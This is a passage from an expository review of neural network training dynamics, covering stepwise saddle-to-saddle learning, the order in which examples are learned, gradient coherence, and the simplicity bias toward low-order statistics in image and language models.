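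They also prove that certain paths keep a wide network effectively narrow. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they remain identical under gradient flow. In most of the networks studied, a unit at zero stays at zero. In ReLU networks, units whose weights are positive multiples of each other stay that way. A network with 100 units in two such groups can compute only what a two-unit network can, until something separates the units within a group. Some of these paths lead from one saddle to another that has one more effective unit.

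Random starting weights are never exactly on such a path, but training brings them close to one. Zhang and colleagues identify two causes, both of which make some weights grow much faster than others.

Linear networks learn one component at a time partly because the components, or modes, of the data differ in strength. When the weights are near zero, they grow along each mode as e^(λt), where λ is proportional to the mode's strength. If the weights start at size ε and the two largest strengths are s₁ and s₂, the second mode is still only about ε^(1 − s₂/s₁) when the first reaches a size of order 1. With strengths 2 and 1 and ε = 0.000001, that is about 0.001. At that point all the hidden units are lined up with the first mode, so the weight matrices are close to rank one.

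The other cause is the starting weights. In some networks, including simplified attention models, a unit's growth rate depends on its own size. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², with solution v(t) = 1/(1/v₀ − t). If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the first reaches 1 at t = 999, when the second is still below 0.01, so an initial difference of about 10% has grown to about a hundredfold. One unit grows while the others stay near zero, so the weights are sparse, as the ICLR 2026 version of the paper emphasises.

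The table sets these causes beside the form that simplicity, measured in effective units, takes in each architecture.

| Architecture | What a simpler solution has | Source of separation in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Lower rank | Data |
| Linear, convolutional | Fewer convolutional kernels | Data |
| Linear self-attention | Fewer attention heads | Starting weights |
| ReLU, fully connected | Fewer kinks | Not derived |

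The two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. Adding hidden units to a linear network barely changed its loss curve, since the strengths of the modes stayed the same. Adding heads to linear self-attention shortened the plateaus, because the largest starting values in a bigger random sample lie closer together. Making all the modes equally strong removed every plateau but the first in linear networks, while the attention model still learned in stages.

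The results on saddles and paths hold for a broad class of networks, including deep ones. The argument that training follows those paths is heuristic, because it uses approximate equations near each saddle. It covers two-layer networks that are linear or quadratic in the weights of each hidden unit. The extension to deeper networks and higher powers of the weights is a conjecture.

### What theorists have proved for ReLU networks

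In *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data*, Town, Lewis and colleagues (2026) proved that two-layer ReLU networks trained on mutually orthogonal inputs jump from saddle to saddle, and that each jump brings one new neuron into use. The proof assumes squared loss, gradient flow and balanced random starting weights, and the result holds in the limit as the size of those weights goes to zero.

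A neuron can help to fit an example only if it is active on that example and its output weight has the same sign as the label. Each condition holds with probability one half at the start, so each neuron can help to fit, or "covers", about a quarter of the examples. While a neuron is still tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of 1/n times the square root of the sum of the squared labels of the examples it covers that no other neuron has fitted. If all labels are +1 or −1, a neuron covering 16 unfitted examples grows at rate 4/n and one covering 9 at rate 3/n. The first neuron to reach a visible size fits all the examples it covers almost at once. Other neurons that covered some of the same examples then grow more slowly, but they keep the size they have already gained.

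This description gives an algorithm that predicts the order and timing of the jumps from the data and starting weights, without training the network. In an experiment with six neurons and 64 examples, the loss dropped at the predicted times. Each new neuron fits about half the remaining labels of its sign, so the network needs few neurons. With 1,000 examples split evenly between positive and negative labels, 40 neurons are enough for about a 99% chance of fitting every label.

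The result applies only to the training set. Real images are far from perpendicular, and the network eventually fits every label, including any wrong ones. The order depends on the size of the labels and on which neurons cover them, so the theorem does not guarantee that the network fits the correct labels first.

*Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) covers Gaussian inputs instead of orthogonal ones. When training starts from small weights, both neurons quickly turn towards the same direction, then grow together until the network is near a saddle. They separate only when training escapes that saddle.

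For deep ReLU networks, proofs cover only the start of the process. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that in the fastest escape direction from the saddle at zero, the later layers are close to rank one. In layer ℓ, the second singular value is smaller than the first by a factor of order ℓ^(1/4). This factor grows slowly, only doubling between layer 16 and layer 256.

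The early layers can be more complex. Bantzis and colleagues placed eight points around a circle with alternating labels and showed that a three-layer network could escape with a first layer of rank two. This escape had a speed of 0.5, compared with 0.414 for the best rank-one escape. In their simulations, gradient descent found the faster route more often in wider networks, but they did not prove that it always would.

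In one experiment, a six-layer network trained on MNIST from small weights showed two plateaus in its loss. After the first plateau, each layer had one dominant singular value, and a second emerged towards the end of training. This is consistent with the rank rising from one saddle to the next, but that pattern remains a conjecture for later saddles in deep ReLU networks.

### When the stages disappear

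Larger starting weights shorten the plateaus and eventually remove them. Ordinary random weights are far from any path on which the network is effectively narrow, so training need not pass near the saddles. But plateaus can occur without small weights. When Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large weights of low rank, its loss fell quickly and then went through plateaus. At intermediate scales, the plateaus were faint, but the network still learned solutions of roughly increasing complexity. A smooth loss curve therefore doesn't show that a network learns everything at once.

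A linear network with a single output also shows no series of stages, because C is then a single row and has only one mode. The same would hold on any of the two-class tasks that the Harvard group used, so the theory does not explain the linear phase the group observed. Networks with tanh units are a different exception. Their weights become close to rank one early in training, because tanh is almost linear near zero, but rank-one weights do not keep a tanh network effectively narrow later on.

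When many modes have closely spaced strengths, the stages merge. Martin and colleagues showed that in very large linear networks the separate jumps become a continuous front that moves from the strongest modes to the weakest, leaving no distinct plateaus to stop at. The order is less certain when the inputs are not whitened, because the directions in which the inputs vary most may differ from those most strongly related to the outputs. The order may also depend on the path training takes.

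More layers make the waits longer. For aligned and balanced weights in L layers, Gusev and colleagues give the equation

dθ/dt = L(λ − θ)θ^(2 − 2/L).

With two layers (L = 2), this is the logistic equation, apart from the factor of 2. With three layers, growth from a small initial value is slower than exponential. Reducing θ₀ from 0.001 to 0.000001 roughly doubles the wait with two layers, but makes it about ten times longer with three.

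The optimizer also affects how the modes are learned. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) found that a six-layer linear network still learned in stages when trained with stochastic rather than full gradient descent, but each mode took longer to learn. Some other optimizers increase all the modes at the same speed, as *To Use or not to Use Muon* shows for spectral gradient descent.

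Rank can also increase in steps without the network pausing at saddles. In *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows*, Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien (2026) studied a variant of gradient flow that measures distances between matrices differently. From a start near zero, the rank of the solution rises one step at a time, but the matrix keeps changing between steps. They warn against extrapolating to other networks from diagonal linear networks, in which each input has its own chain of weights and theorists can calculate every jump. In their variant, a flat loss curve would not signal that the rank is about to increase, so someone who wanted a model of a particular rank would have to measure the rank directly.

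## Which training examples are learned first

Modes, frequencies and polynomial degrees are components of a function, and they are hard to observe directly outside solvable models. It is easier to record which training examples a network classifies correctly, and when. On real images, separately trained networks get the same examples right first. This matters for early stopping because a network stopped early will misclassify the examples that networks learn late.

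### One epoch from 100 starting points

If a network memorised its training set one example at a time, no example should be reliably easier to learn than another. To test this, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a fully connected network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points, reshuffling the data each time. They then counted how many of the 100 networks misclassified each of 1,000 examples.

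Chance alone would spread these counts a little. If every example had a 50% chance of being wrong, about 19 in 20 would fail between 40 and 60 times. When the researchers replaced the images with random noise, the counts closely followed this kind of chance pattern. With real images and labels, the spread was much wider, and many examples were consistently right or wrong.

Real images with random labels varied much less than correctly labelled ones in how early the network learned them, but more than chance would explain. Arpit and colleagues took this as a sign that the network was still using some shared patterns. For instance, a few similar images may have received the same random label.

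They also measured how strongly the pixels of each example affected the loss later in training. Only some examples had a large effect when the data were real digits, but nearly all did when the data were random, as one would expect if the network had to store each random example separately.

### Agreement between networks throughout training

In *Let's Agree to Agree*, Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall (2020) tracked the learning order beyond the first epoch. They trained many copies of one architecture from different random weights and calculated the share of copies that classified each example correctly at each stage of training. Suppose ten copies each classify 60% of the images correctly. If their errors are independent, most images will have a share near 0.6. If the copies have all learned the same images, 60% of the images will have a share of 1 and the rest a share of 0.

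The results were close to the second case. With 27 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, most images had a share near 0 or 1 after a few epochs, and further training moved images from 0 to 1. Few moved back, which supports the retention claim for individual examples. The pattern also appeared in a text task, where networks had to identify the programming language a question was about. When the researchers split a set of clothing images into 60 parts, networks trained on different parts still learned the images in a common test set in almost the same order.

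An example's accessibility score is its share averaged over several stages of training, so the score is higher the earlier the networks learn the example. The table shows how well these scores agree between different kinds of model. VGG is a family of convolutional networks. AdaBoost is a non-neural method that combines many simple classifiers, here linear ones, and trains each new one with extra weight on the images the earlier ones got wrong.

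| Dataset | Models compared | Correlation of scores |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 and ResNet-50 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 and DenseNet | 0.97 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 and AlexNet | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small VGG and VGG-19 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small VGG and AdaBoost on pixels | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | Small VGG and AdaBoost on features from a trained network | 0.05 |

These correlations are between group averages, which smooth out the differences between individual runs. The first row compares two groups of 13 copies. If the copies are interchangeable, a correlation of 0.99 between the averages corresponds to roughly 0.9 between single copies, which is still high.

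AlexNet has a final error of 45%, against 24% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 first learned the images that AlexNet could learn, then went on to others. Hacohen and colleagues saw the same thing when they removed every non-linear operation from the small VGG network. On photographs of five kinds of small mammal, the linear version reached 43% accuracy and the original 56%. Early in training, at equal accuracy, the two versions had learned roughly the same images. The Harvard group had found this kind of overlap using a quite different measure, its performance correlation.

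The order depends on both the images and the learning method. The AdaBoost rows show that another method learns the same images in a different order, and the researchers found no common order when networks learned synthetic images of striped patches, points from two overlapping Gaussian clouds, or photographs with random labels. *Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) reports a similar finding, that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize".

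Hacohen and colleagues also found examples that were easy in one dataset and hard in another, and concluded that an example's ease depends on the rest of the dataset. They give no figures, but later experiments support their conclusion.

### Changing the order

Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur (2020), in *When Do Curricula Work?*, compared 142 combinations of architecture and optimizer on CIFAR-10. For each image, they recorded the epoch from which a network classified it correctly for the rest of training. The order in which images were learned was much more consistent among convolutional networks than between convolutional and fully connected ones, and more consistent still within one type of convolutional network. The high ImageNet correlations above are all between convolutional networks, so the order is probably less universal than they suggest.

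An example's difficulty can be measured by the epoch at which a network learns it, by the loss on it partway through training, or by its c-score, which is the chance that a network gets it right when it was not in the training set. These measures ranked CIFAR-10 images similarly. But after 180 epochs, the training loss of an 18-layer ResNet no longer agreed with the other measures, perhaps because the network had memorised everything by then.

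Kishida and Nakayama (2019), in *Empirical Study of Easy and Hard Examples in CNN Training*, found a similar break between early and final loss. They took the 10% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss early in training and the 10% with the lowest loss at the end. Depending on the network, the two sets shared 13% to 24% of their images, compared with the 10% expected by chance. For the images with the highest loss, the overlap was 17% to 28%. An image's loss at the end of training is therefore a poor guide to whether the network learned it early.

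To see whether they could reverse the order, Wu and colleagues trained networks on only the hardest fifth of the images for the first 80% of training, and on all the images after that. The networks then learned the hard images sooner. How easy an image is to learn therefore depends partly on the training order. If the easy images were easy in themselves, a network trained on hard ones might be expected to get the easy ones right without having trained on them.

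Wu and colleagues tried 540 schedules, some with easy images first, some with hard images first and some in random order. None improved accuracy significantly over ordinary training on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Easy-first schedules did help on CIFAR-100 when training was cut from 35,200 steps to 1,760 or 352.

### Examples that share a gradient

Kishida and Nakayama noticed that the easy images in a class look alike, while the hard ones are varied. They suggested that if most dogs in a dataset are white, the white dogs produce similar gradients, which dominate the early updates, so the model learns the black dogs later. Chatterjee and Zielinski developed this idea into a general explanation, in which an example is easy if its gradient points the same way as those of many other examples, so that most training steps help the model learn it.

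A linear model with eleven training examples, all with label 1, shows the effect. Each of the first ten examples has two inputs equal to 1, one that all ten share and one of its own. The eleventh also has two inputs equal to 1, but it shares neither with any other example. All other inputs are zero. The eleven gradients have the same length at the start, and the model would learn each example equally fast if trained on it alone.

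Together, they train at different speeds. With zero starting weights and half the mean squared error as the loss, the average gradient has size 10/11 on the shared weight and 1/11 on each of the others. A step with learning rate η raises the prediction for each of the ten by η(10/11 + 1/11) = η, and the prediction for the eleventh by only 2η/11. Under gradient flow, the remaining errors at time t are

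e^(−t) for the ten, and e^(−2t/11) for the eleventh.

The first ten examples are 90% fitted at t = 2.3. The eleventh example is only 34% fitted by then and reaches 90% at t = 12.7. If nine more examples shared one of its inputs in the same way, it would train exactly as fast as the first ten, even though the example would not have changed.

Whether to stop at t = 2.3 depends on what the eleventh example represents. By then, a new example with the shared input and an unfamiliar second input already gets a prediction of 0.82, compared with 0.91 at the end of training. Most of the later training is spent fitting the eleventh example, which is useful if that example belongs to a rare group that will appear again but wasted if it is a one-off. Kishida and Nakayama's experiments suggest that hard examples are often valuable on clean image datasets. Removing mainly hard images from the training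 set lowered accuracy more than removing images at random, while removing a moderate number of easy ones did little harm.

Chatterjee and Zielinski measure agreement among gradients, which they call coherence, by dividing the squared length of the average gradient by the average squared length of the individual gradients. For m examples, the result is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if they are all at right angles to one another. Multiplying by m gives roughly the number of examples that benefit from a step on any one of them. For the ten examples above, this number is 5.5, and they also train 5.5 times faster than the eleventh.

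To test the explanation on photographs, the researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet eight times, stopping each run at 50% training accuracy. Of the 1.28 million training images, about 252,000 were classified correctly in all eight runs and 249,000 in none. If each run had classified a random half correctly, each group would have contained only about 5,000 images. The researchers then built an easy and a hard dataset, each with half a million training images. Coherence was much higher during training on the easy one.

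Chatterjee and Zielinski trained AlexNet on one image at a time to check whether easy images had some advantage of their own, such as larger gradients. An easy image took 43.1 steps on average and a hard one 40.8, a difference that was not statistically significant. The network learns easy images faster only when it trains on them together with other images, as in the example with eleven points.

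An experiment that changed the update rule gives more direct evidence that shared gradient directions matter. In ordinary SGD, the update averages the gradients of several small batches. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead took the median of three batch gradients, separately for each weight, which removes much of the gradient that appears in only one batch. They used a version of ImageNet in which noise replaced half the images. Ordinary SGD fitted both halves, but the median version learned only the real images.

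The direction of the gradients also seems to matter more than their size. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studied training with steps so large that the sharpness stays near the stability limit of 2/η. There, a group of outlying examples gained an advantage when they all lay in the same direction from the rest of the data. Randomising their directions while keeping their distances the same removed the advantage.

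Coherence is less useful for predicting which examples a network will learn first. *Gradient-Weight Alignment as a Train-Time Proxy for Generalization in Classification Tasks* (2025) found that coherence, measured as the average alignment between pairs of gradients, takes a lot of computation and fluctuates widely early in training. In the first few steps, coherence can be high even on random data, when every example moves the network away from a badly scaled initialization.

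### Growing complexity, or just more points

Chatterjee and Zielinski use their explanation to question whether gradient descent learns functions of increasing complexity. They think a network fits the examples with the most in common first and the unusual ones last. Its function may look more complex over time simply because it passes through more points.

Some of the evidence for growing complexity is open to this objection. Arpit and colleagues measured complexity as the share of validation images whose predicted class changes when each pixel is altered by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little to see. This share rose during training and then levelled off, but it also did so on random images and random labels, where the network has few simple patterns to learn first. A rise in this measure therefore does not show that a network learns simple patterns first.

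Chatterjee and Zielinski tested the idea that training first draws a simple boundary and then refines it. If it did, the examples learned late should lie close to the boundary, and a network trained only on them should place it well enough to classify the easy ones. But a network trained on hard ImageNet images classified only 17% of easy test images correctly, compared with 71% for one trained on easy images. This is evidence against a single boundary that training gradually sharpens, but weaker evidence against simple-first learning in general. Hard images probably include many ambiguous and mislabelled ones, which would make them poor training data for any purpose, and classifying them may depend on different features.

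The objection does not apply to other evidence that networks learn functions in a certain order. In Rahaman and colleagues' sine-wave experiment, every training point's target combined all the waves, so the network could not have learned the slow ones first just by fitting some points before others. Deep linear networks likewise learn each mode across all the examples at once.

The linear classifier explained far more of the network's success than an equally accurate random classifier did, so the number of correctly classified images cannot account for the difference. The evidence for a linear phase therefore also holds. Hacohen and colleagues also compared linear and non-linear networks at equal accuracy.

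The two accounts overlap more than the objection suggests. Examples that share a gradient direction give the neural tangent kernel a large eigenvalue, and in high-dimensional data without a few dominant directions, the large eigenvalues belong mostly to linear functions. The network learns simple functions first in that setting because many examples support them at once. But if most examples in a dataset shared some complicated pattern, coherence would favour that pattern, and the network could learn it before simpler ones.

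### Learning order in language models

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds similar regularities in language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. For a typical token, the loss stayed flat, fell over a short interval and levelled off again. The fall came at a similar time in three runs with different random seeds. The whole model's loss curve is smooth because it averages many such falls at different times.

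They examined the order more closely on a synthetic task with ten levels of difficulty. Two models trained on different mixtures of the levels learned 5,955 shared test examples in similar orders, with a correlation of 0.87, though the orders agreed less for examples learned late. It was also easy to change when the model learned examples. Wang and colleagues resumed training at three points and moved a tenth of the sampling from examples the model had already learned to those it was due to learn next. The model reached a target loss 2.3 to 5.6 times sooner, mainly because it learned more examples earlier. The loss on each example fell no more sharply than before. Extra training on examples the model was due to learn much later made little difference.

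The order is also fairly stable when language models learn from human preferences between pairs of answers. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) found a consistent order for 300 test examples across 40 combinations of model size and training subset.

*What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared the order in which models learn whole skills. It tested ten models from four families on 91 small tasks and recorded when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task. The order was similar across models, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93, even though the families had different training data. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

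Some of the tasks combined two others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than either of its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both. The consistency across models also depends on how learning is defined. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead recorded the point at which each model reached a set fraction of its own best score. By that measure, a weak model can count as having learned a task early without ever being able to do it.

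## Averages before finer statistics, in images and in text

Researchers can also describe what a network learns first by the input statistics its predictions depend on. A network might tell two classes of photograph apart by their average colours, by which pixels tend to be bright together, or by finer patterns such as outlines. Networks tend to learn to use these in that order, a tendency called the distributional simplicity bias.

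### Means, covariances and the rest

Suppose each example is a point (x₁, x₂). Points of the first class evenly fill a rectangle with x₁ between −2 and 4 and x₂ between 0 and 2. Points of the second class evenly fill one with x₁ between −4 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 0. The line x₂ = 0 separates the classes perfectly.

The class means, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), are first-order statistics. Someone who knew only the means would put the boundary halfway between them and predict the first class when x₁ + x₂ > 0. This rule gets one point in six wrong.

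Covariances are second-order statistics. The covariance of two inputs is the average product of their deviations from their means, and an input's covariance with itself is its variance. Here each class has a variance of 3 along the first axis and 1/3 along the second. The class means are equally far apart along both axes, but that distance is more informative along the second, where the points are less spread out. Fisher's linear discriminant, a classical rule, takes this into account. Here it divides each difference between the means by the variance along that axis, so it predicts the first class when x₁ + 9x₂ > 0. It gets one point in 54 wrong.

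Removing the remaining errors requires higher-order statistics, which are averages of products of three or more inputs. Two Gaussian clouds with the same means and covariances as the rectangles would overlap, and no classifier could do better on them than Fisher's rule. The rectangles have sharp edges, which first make a difference in the fourth-order statistics. Along each axis, the average fourth power of the deviation is 1.8 times the squared variance for a rectangle and 3 times for a Gaussian.

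Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a single neuron on two rectangles like these, with extra inputs of pure noise. The neuron outputs σ(λ), where σ is S-shaped and λ is the weighted sum of the inputs. With squared loss, the weights move in proportion to the average of

(y − σ(λ))·σ′(λ)·x.

Expanding σ in powers of λ separates the statistics. The term without λ contains the average of yx, which is half the difference between the class means, so the weights first turn in that direction. Adding the λ term, which contains products of two inputs, makes the weights settle at Fisher's discriminant. The λ² term adds no new information. The λ³ term contains products of four inputs and pushes the weights towards the perfect boundary. In simulations, the neuron's boundary went through these stages in the same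 order.

The boundary was a straight line throughout, so a test for linearity would not have detected the change. The amount of data had a similar effect to training time. With few training examples and early stopping, the neuron did equally well on the rectangles whether it had trained on them or on matching Gaussian clouds.

### Copies of CIFAR-10 with less detail

This calculation is hard to extend even to two-layer networks, so Refinetti and colleagues tested larger networks by changing the training data. They used three copies of the CIFAR-10 training set, each closer to the original than the one before. They trained the same 18-layer ResNet on the original and on each copy, then tested all four networks on real CIFAR-10 images.

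| Copy | What it preserves | Steps for which accuracy matched training on the original |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian samples, one distribution per class | Mean and covariance of each class | About 50 |
| Images from ten generative networks, one per class | Mean, covariance and some finer patterns | About 1,000 |
| CIFAR-5m, made with a diffusion model | More of the finer patterns | About 2,000 |

The stage in which means and covariances are enough is very short. With 128 images per step, 50 steps cover an eighth of one epoch, and the full runs lasted 200 epochs. The later stages are less clearly defined, because any distribution with third-order structure of its own also has structure at higher orders. The researchers therefore could not build a copy of the data with structure up to third order and none beyond.

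The order was the same in a two-layer network, several convolutional networks and a vision transformer, which treats an image as a sequence of patches. It also appeared in a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, whose weights were large and strongly correlated. This suggests that the order doesn't arise only because random starting weights favour low-order statistics.

*A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks* (2026) separates the statistics differently, by treating an image patch as a sum of waves. The amplitudes determine the covariances between pixels. The phases, which set where the crests fall, carry the higher-order structure, such as the alignment of many waves at an edge. Networks learned to use the amplitudes before the phases.

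The matching accuracies in the ResNet runs are limited evidence, though, since two equally accurate networks can be right on different images.

### Editing and deleting statistics

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones. If a network relies only on means and covariances, giving images of one class the means and covariances of another should change its answer, but deleting everything except those statistics should not.

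For the first test, they changed the images of one class as little as possible to give them the mean and covariance of another class. For a single pixel, this is a shift and a rescaling. Suppose a pixel averages 150 in aeroplanes with a standard deviation of 20, and 110 in trucks with a standard deviation of 40. An aeroplane's value of 170, which is one standard deviation above the aeroplane mean, becomes 110 + 40 = 150. The full method transforms all pixels together, so their correlations also match.

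A network that still recognised the original object would almost never choose the new class, and one that guessed at random would choose it 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, chose it for over 40% of the edited images after 1,024 steps. Edits that mainly changed the means worked best earlier, at about step 512, and had largely stopped working by about step 4,096 of 65,536.

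For the second test, the researchers generated images that matched the low-order statistics of each class but were otherwise as random as possible. For one set they drew every pixel independently, and for another they drew Gaussian samples with covariances matching each class. The fake CIFAR-10 images look nothing like aeroplanes or frogs to a person, but early in training the networks classified many of them correctly, and on some datasets they did better on the independent-pixel images than on real ones. Accuracy on the independent-pixel images peaked earlier and lower than accuracy on the Gaussian samples.

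By the end of training, accuracy on the fakes had fallen, often to below 10%. The fall was small on MNIST, where means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits. The size of the network made little difference.

### Lost or outvoted

This fall need not conflict with the Harvard group's claim that a network keeps its early linear part, because the two results concern different inputs. The Harvard group measured retention on ordinary test images, where low-order statistics and finer patterns usually indicate the same class. Belrose and colleagues removed the finer patterns or made them indicate a different class from the low-order statistics.

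Suppose a two-class network adds two scores. The first, learned early, is +1 or −1 depending on average colours, and is right for 80% of images. The second, learned later, is +3 or −3 depending on outlines, and is right for 95% of real images. The second score is larger, so it always determines the predicted class, and the network is 95% accurate on real images. Gaussian samples have no proper outlines, so the second score is arbitrary and accuracy falls to 50%. The first score has not changed and would still be right 80% of the time by itself.

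The retention claim therefore holds for ordinary images, but not in the stronger form that the trained network still classifies by colour when colour is the only information it has. Behavioural tests cannot show whether the early rule was erased during training or only overridden by later ones. Answering that requires examining the network's internals, which researchers have done for language models.

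### Words, then pairs, then longer sequences

The simplest statistic of a text is how often each word or token occurs, called its unigram frequency. Bigram frequencies count pairs of neighbouring tokens, trigram frequencies count triples, and n-gram is the general term. These frequencies correspond to means, covariances and higher-order statistics. If we represent each position in a text by a list of zeros with a single 1 for the token that occurs there, the average of each entry is the frequency of its token, and the average product of entries from two positions is the frequency of a pair. Belrose and colleagues proved this correspondence in general.

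Belrose and colleagues then generated text from unigram and bigram frequencies alone and measured how well the Pythia models predicted it. Pythia is a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights and many saved checkpoints. The loss on this artificial text reached a low point between steps 64 and 256, rose until about step 1,024, and then fell again. The second fall probably has a different cause. Later in training, the 12-billion-weight model predicted tokens late in a sequence better than early ones, which suggests that it was inferring the artificial text's statistics from the preceding tokens. In the smaller models, the loss eventually rose again. Belrose and colleagues speculate that small models lack the capacity to keep the early statistics alongside what they learn later.

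Not every test shows such a decline. In *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024) made copies of a Wikipedia text collection that preserved only interactions among limited numbers of tokens, with a different limit for each copy. They trained a model to fill in masked words in the original text and measured its loss on each copy over the course of training. For about the first 20 epochs, the losses were close. After about 60 epochs, the loss levelled off without rising on the copies with low limits, while it kept falling on those with high limits.

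*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) is the widest survey of these stages. It covers 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, each trained on one of two text collections. Most are transformers, but the researchers also trained models of two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which do not use standard attention. They trained all three designs on the same text in the same order, with six random seeds for each design.

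They recorded the probability that each checkpoint assigned to more than 110,000 words in natural sentences that were not in the training data. In every kind of model, the correlation of these probabilities with unigram frequency peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on up to sequences of five words. The correlations with shorter sequences fell as those with longer ones rose. From step 80 onwards, the three designs' predictions correlated with one another at 0.93 or higher.

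A regression predicted the models' log-probabilities from three simple statistics: a word's frequency, its probability based on five-word sequences, and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When the influence of word frequency peaked, the three together explained 86% to 98% of the variation. That share then fell, but it stayed above half even in the largest models. Larger models moved further away from word frequency than small ones did, but all of them still gave common words more probability than the longer sequences justified.

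Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may itself produce these stages. The similar results across such different designs support this, although the Mamba and RWKV models were small, with at most 169 million weights, and were trained on only about two billion tokens. All the test sentences were in English. A high correlation with five-word sequences also doesn't show that a model works by counting them.

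The stages can also appear as plateaus in the loss. In *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025) studied a small transformer that had to infer a new n-gram rule from each sequence. They proved that the gradient is close to zero at solutions that use shorter n-grams, much like at the saddle points of linear networks.

The Pythia models' predictions correlate most strongly with bigram and trigram statistics at about step 1,000, after two billion tokens. According to *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026), this is also when the models best predict how long people spend reading each word. Stopping there would therefore suit someone modeling human reading, although generating good text requires far more training.

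### Pair statistics inside trained models

A language model's predictions stop resembling bigram predictions early in training, but the model retains the bigram statistics. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) looked for the smallest set of weights that could still make bigram predictions with all the others set to zero. They froze the trained model and gave each weight outside the embeddings a multiplier between 0 and 1. They then trained the multipliers to reproduce bigram probabilities, with a penalty for keeping too many weights, and gradually forced each one to 0 or 1.

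They measured success by the correlation between the subnetwork's surprisal at each token and that of a true bigram model. In all eight models they studied, the best subnetwork had a correlation above 0.95, and about ten million weights were enough to get close to the best result, regardless of model size. In the Pythia model with a billion weights, 0.17% of the non-embedding weights gave a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

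The subnetworks reproduced bigram predictions best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's predictions had most resembled bigrams. The model was therefore still improving its bigram statistics after other things had begun to dominate its output. These statistics later became less compact, as the correlation with half a million weights fell from about 0.949 at step 4,000 to 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that the model had partly reused those weights for subtler predictions.

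Since the multipliers are trained to produce bigram predictions, the search might create a bigram model where the original had none. It found weaker subnetworks even in untrained models. Removing the subnetwork from the trained model gives better evidence, because the model then repeated a single common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from each layer had almost no effect.

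*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) reports a similar result for single words. In fully trained models from four families, one direction in the model's internal space encodes word frequencies. In Pythia, this direction appears within the first few thousand training steps.

Language models, then, are better described as overriding the early statistics than as erasing them. This supports the retention claim more strongly than the image experiments do, because it does not depend on high accuracy keeping old and new predictions in agreement. Nobody has run the equivalent search on the image networks that Belrose and colleagues tested, so the early rule may have been erased in those networks.

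### Early errors that last

Keeping the statistics it learned early can also harm a model. Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a transformer on 100 million words and tested it throughout training on 67 types of grammatical contrast. Each type has 1,000 pairs of sentences. In each pair, one sentence is acceptable and the other is not, and the model should assign a higher probability to the acceptable one.

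In 34 types, the model on average preferred the acceptable sentences both early and late in training. In nine, its preference was wrong early and right late. In 24, its preference was wrong in both periods, although for one of these it had become right by the last few checkpoints. The preference did not go from right to wrong in any type.

Manna and colleagues attribute many of the lasting errors to misleading word pairs. One type of test contrasts "Patrick is irritating to talk to" with the unacceptable "Patrick is about to talk to". The mistake is clear only at the end of the second sentence, where "talk to" has no object. But "is about" is 649 times as common as "is irritating" in a large collection of American English, so a model that uses only neighbouring words assigns the wrong sentence a higher probability. If the model learns this pattern early, later evidence may be too weak to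 reverse it.

Of the 24 types with wrong preferences, the researchers judged 14 to be fair tests of this explanation, and 12 of those fitted it. They judged by inspecting the sentences and had not yet compared the results with an actual bigram model. A simpler possibility is that the model did not get stuck but still relies heavily on word pairs at the end of training because it is small and had little training data. To show that the early stage causes the errors, researchers would have to change the word pairs only in the early training text and see whether the final preferences change. Under either explanation, early stopping would not avoid these errors, because they are there from the start.

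### Learning without labels

Diffusion models, which generate images, learn to remove noise from pictures. In *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026) trained one on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about 1,000 steps, it removed noise equally well from real images and from Gaussian samples with the same mean and covariance. After that it did better on the real images, so it had begun to use higher-order statistics.

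The theory explains the delay using simple data. Each input is a list of d numbers that looks like pure noise except along two directions. The first has a larger variance than the other directions. The second has ordinary variance but a non-Gaussian distribution, so only fourth-order statistics can reveal it. The model is a single neuron whose weight vector has fixed length, and every training step uses a new example.

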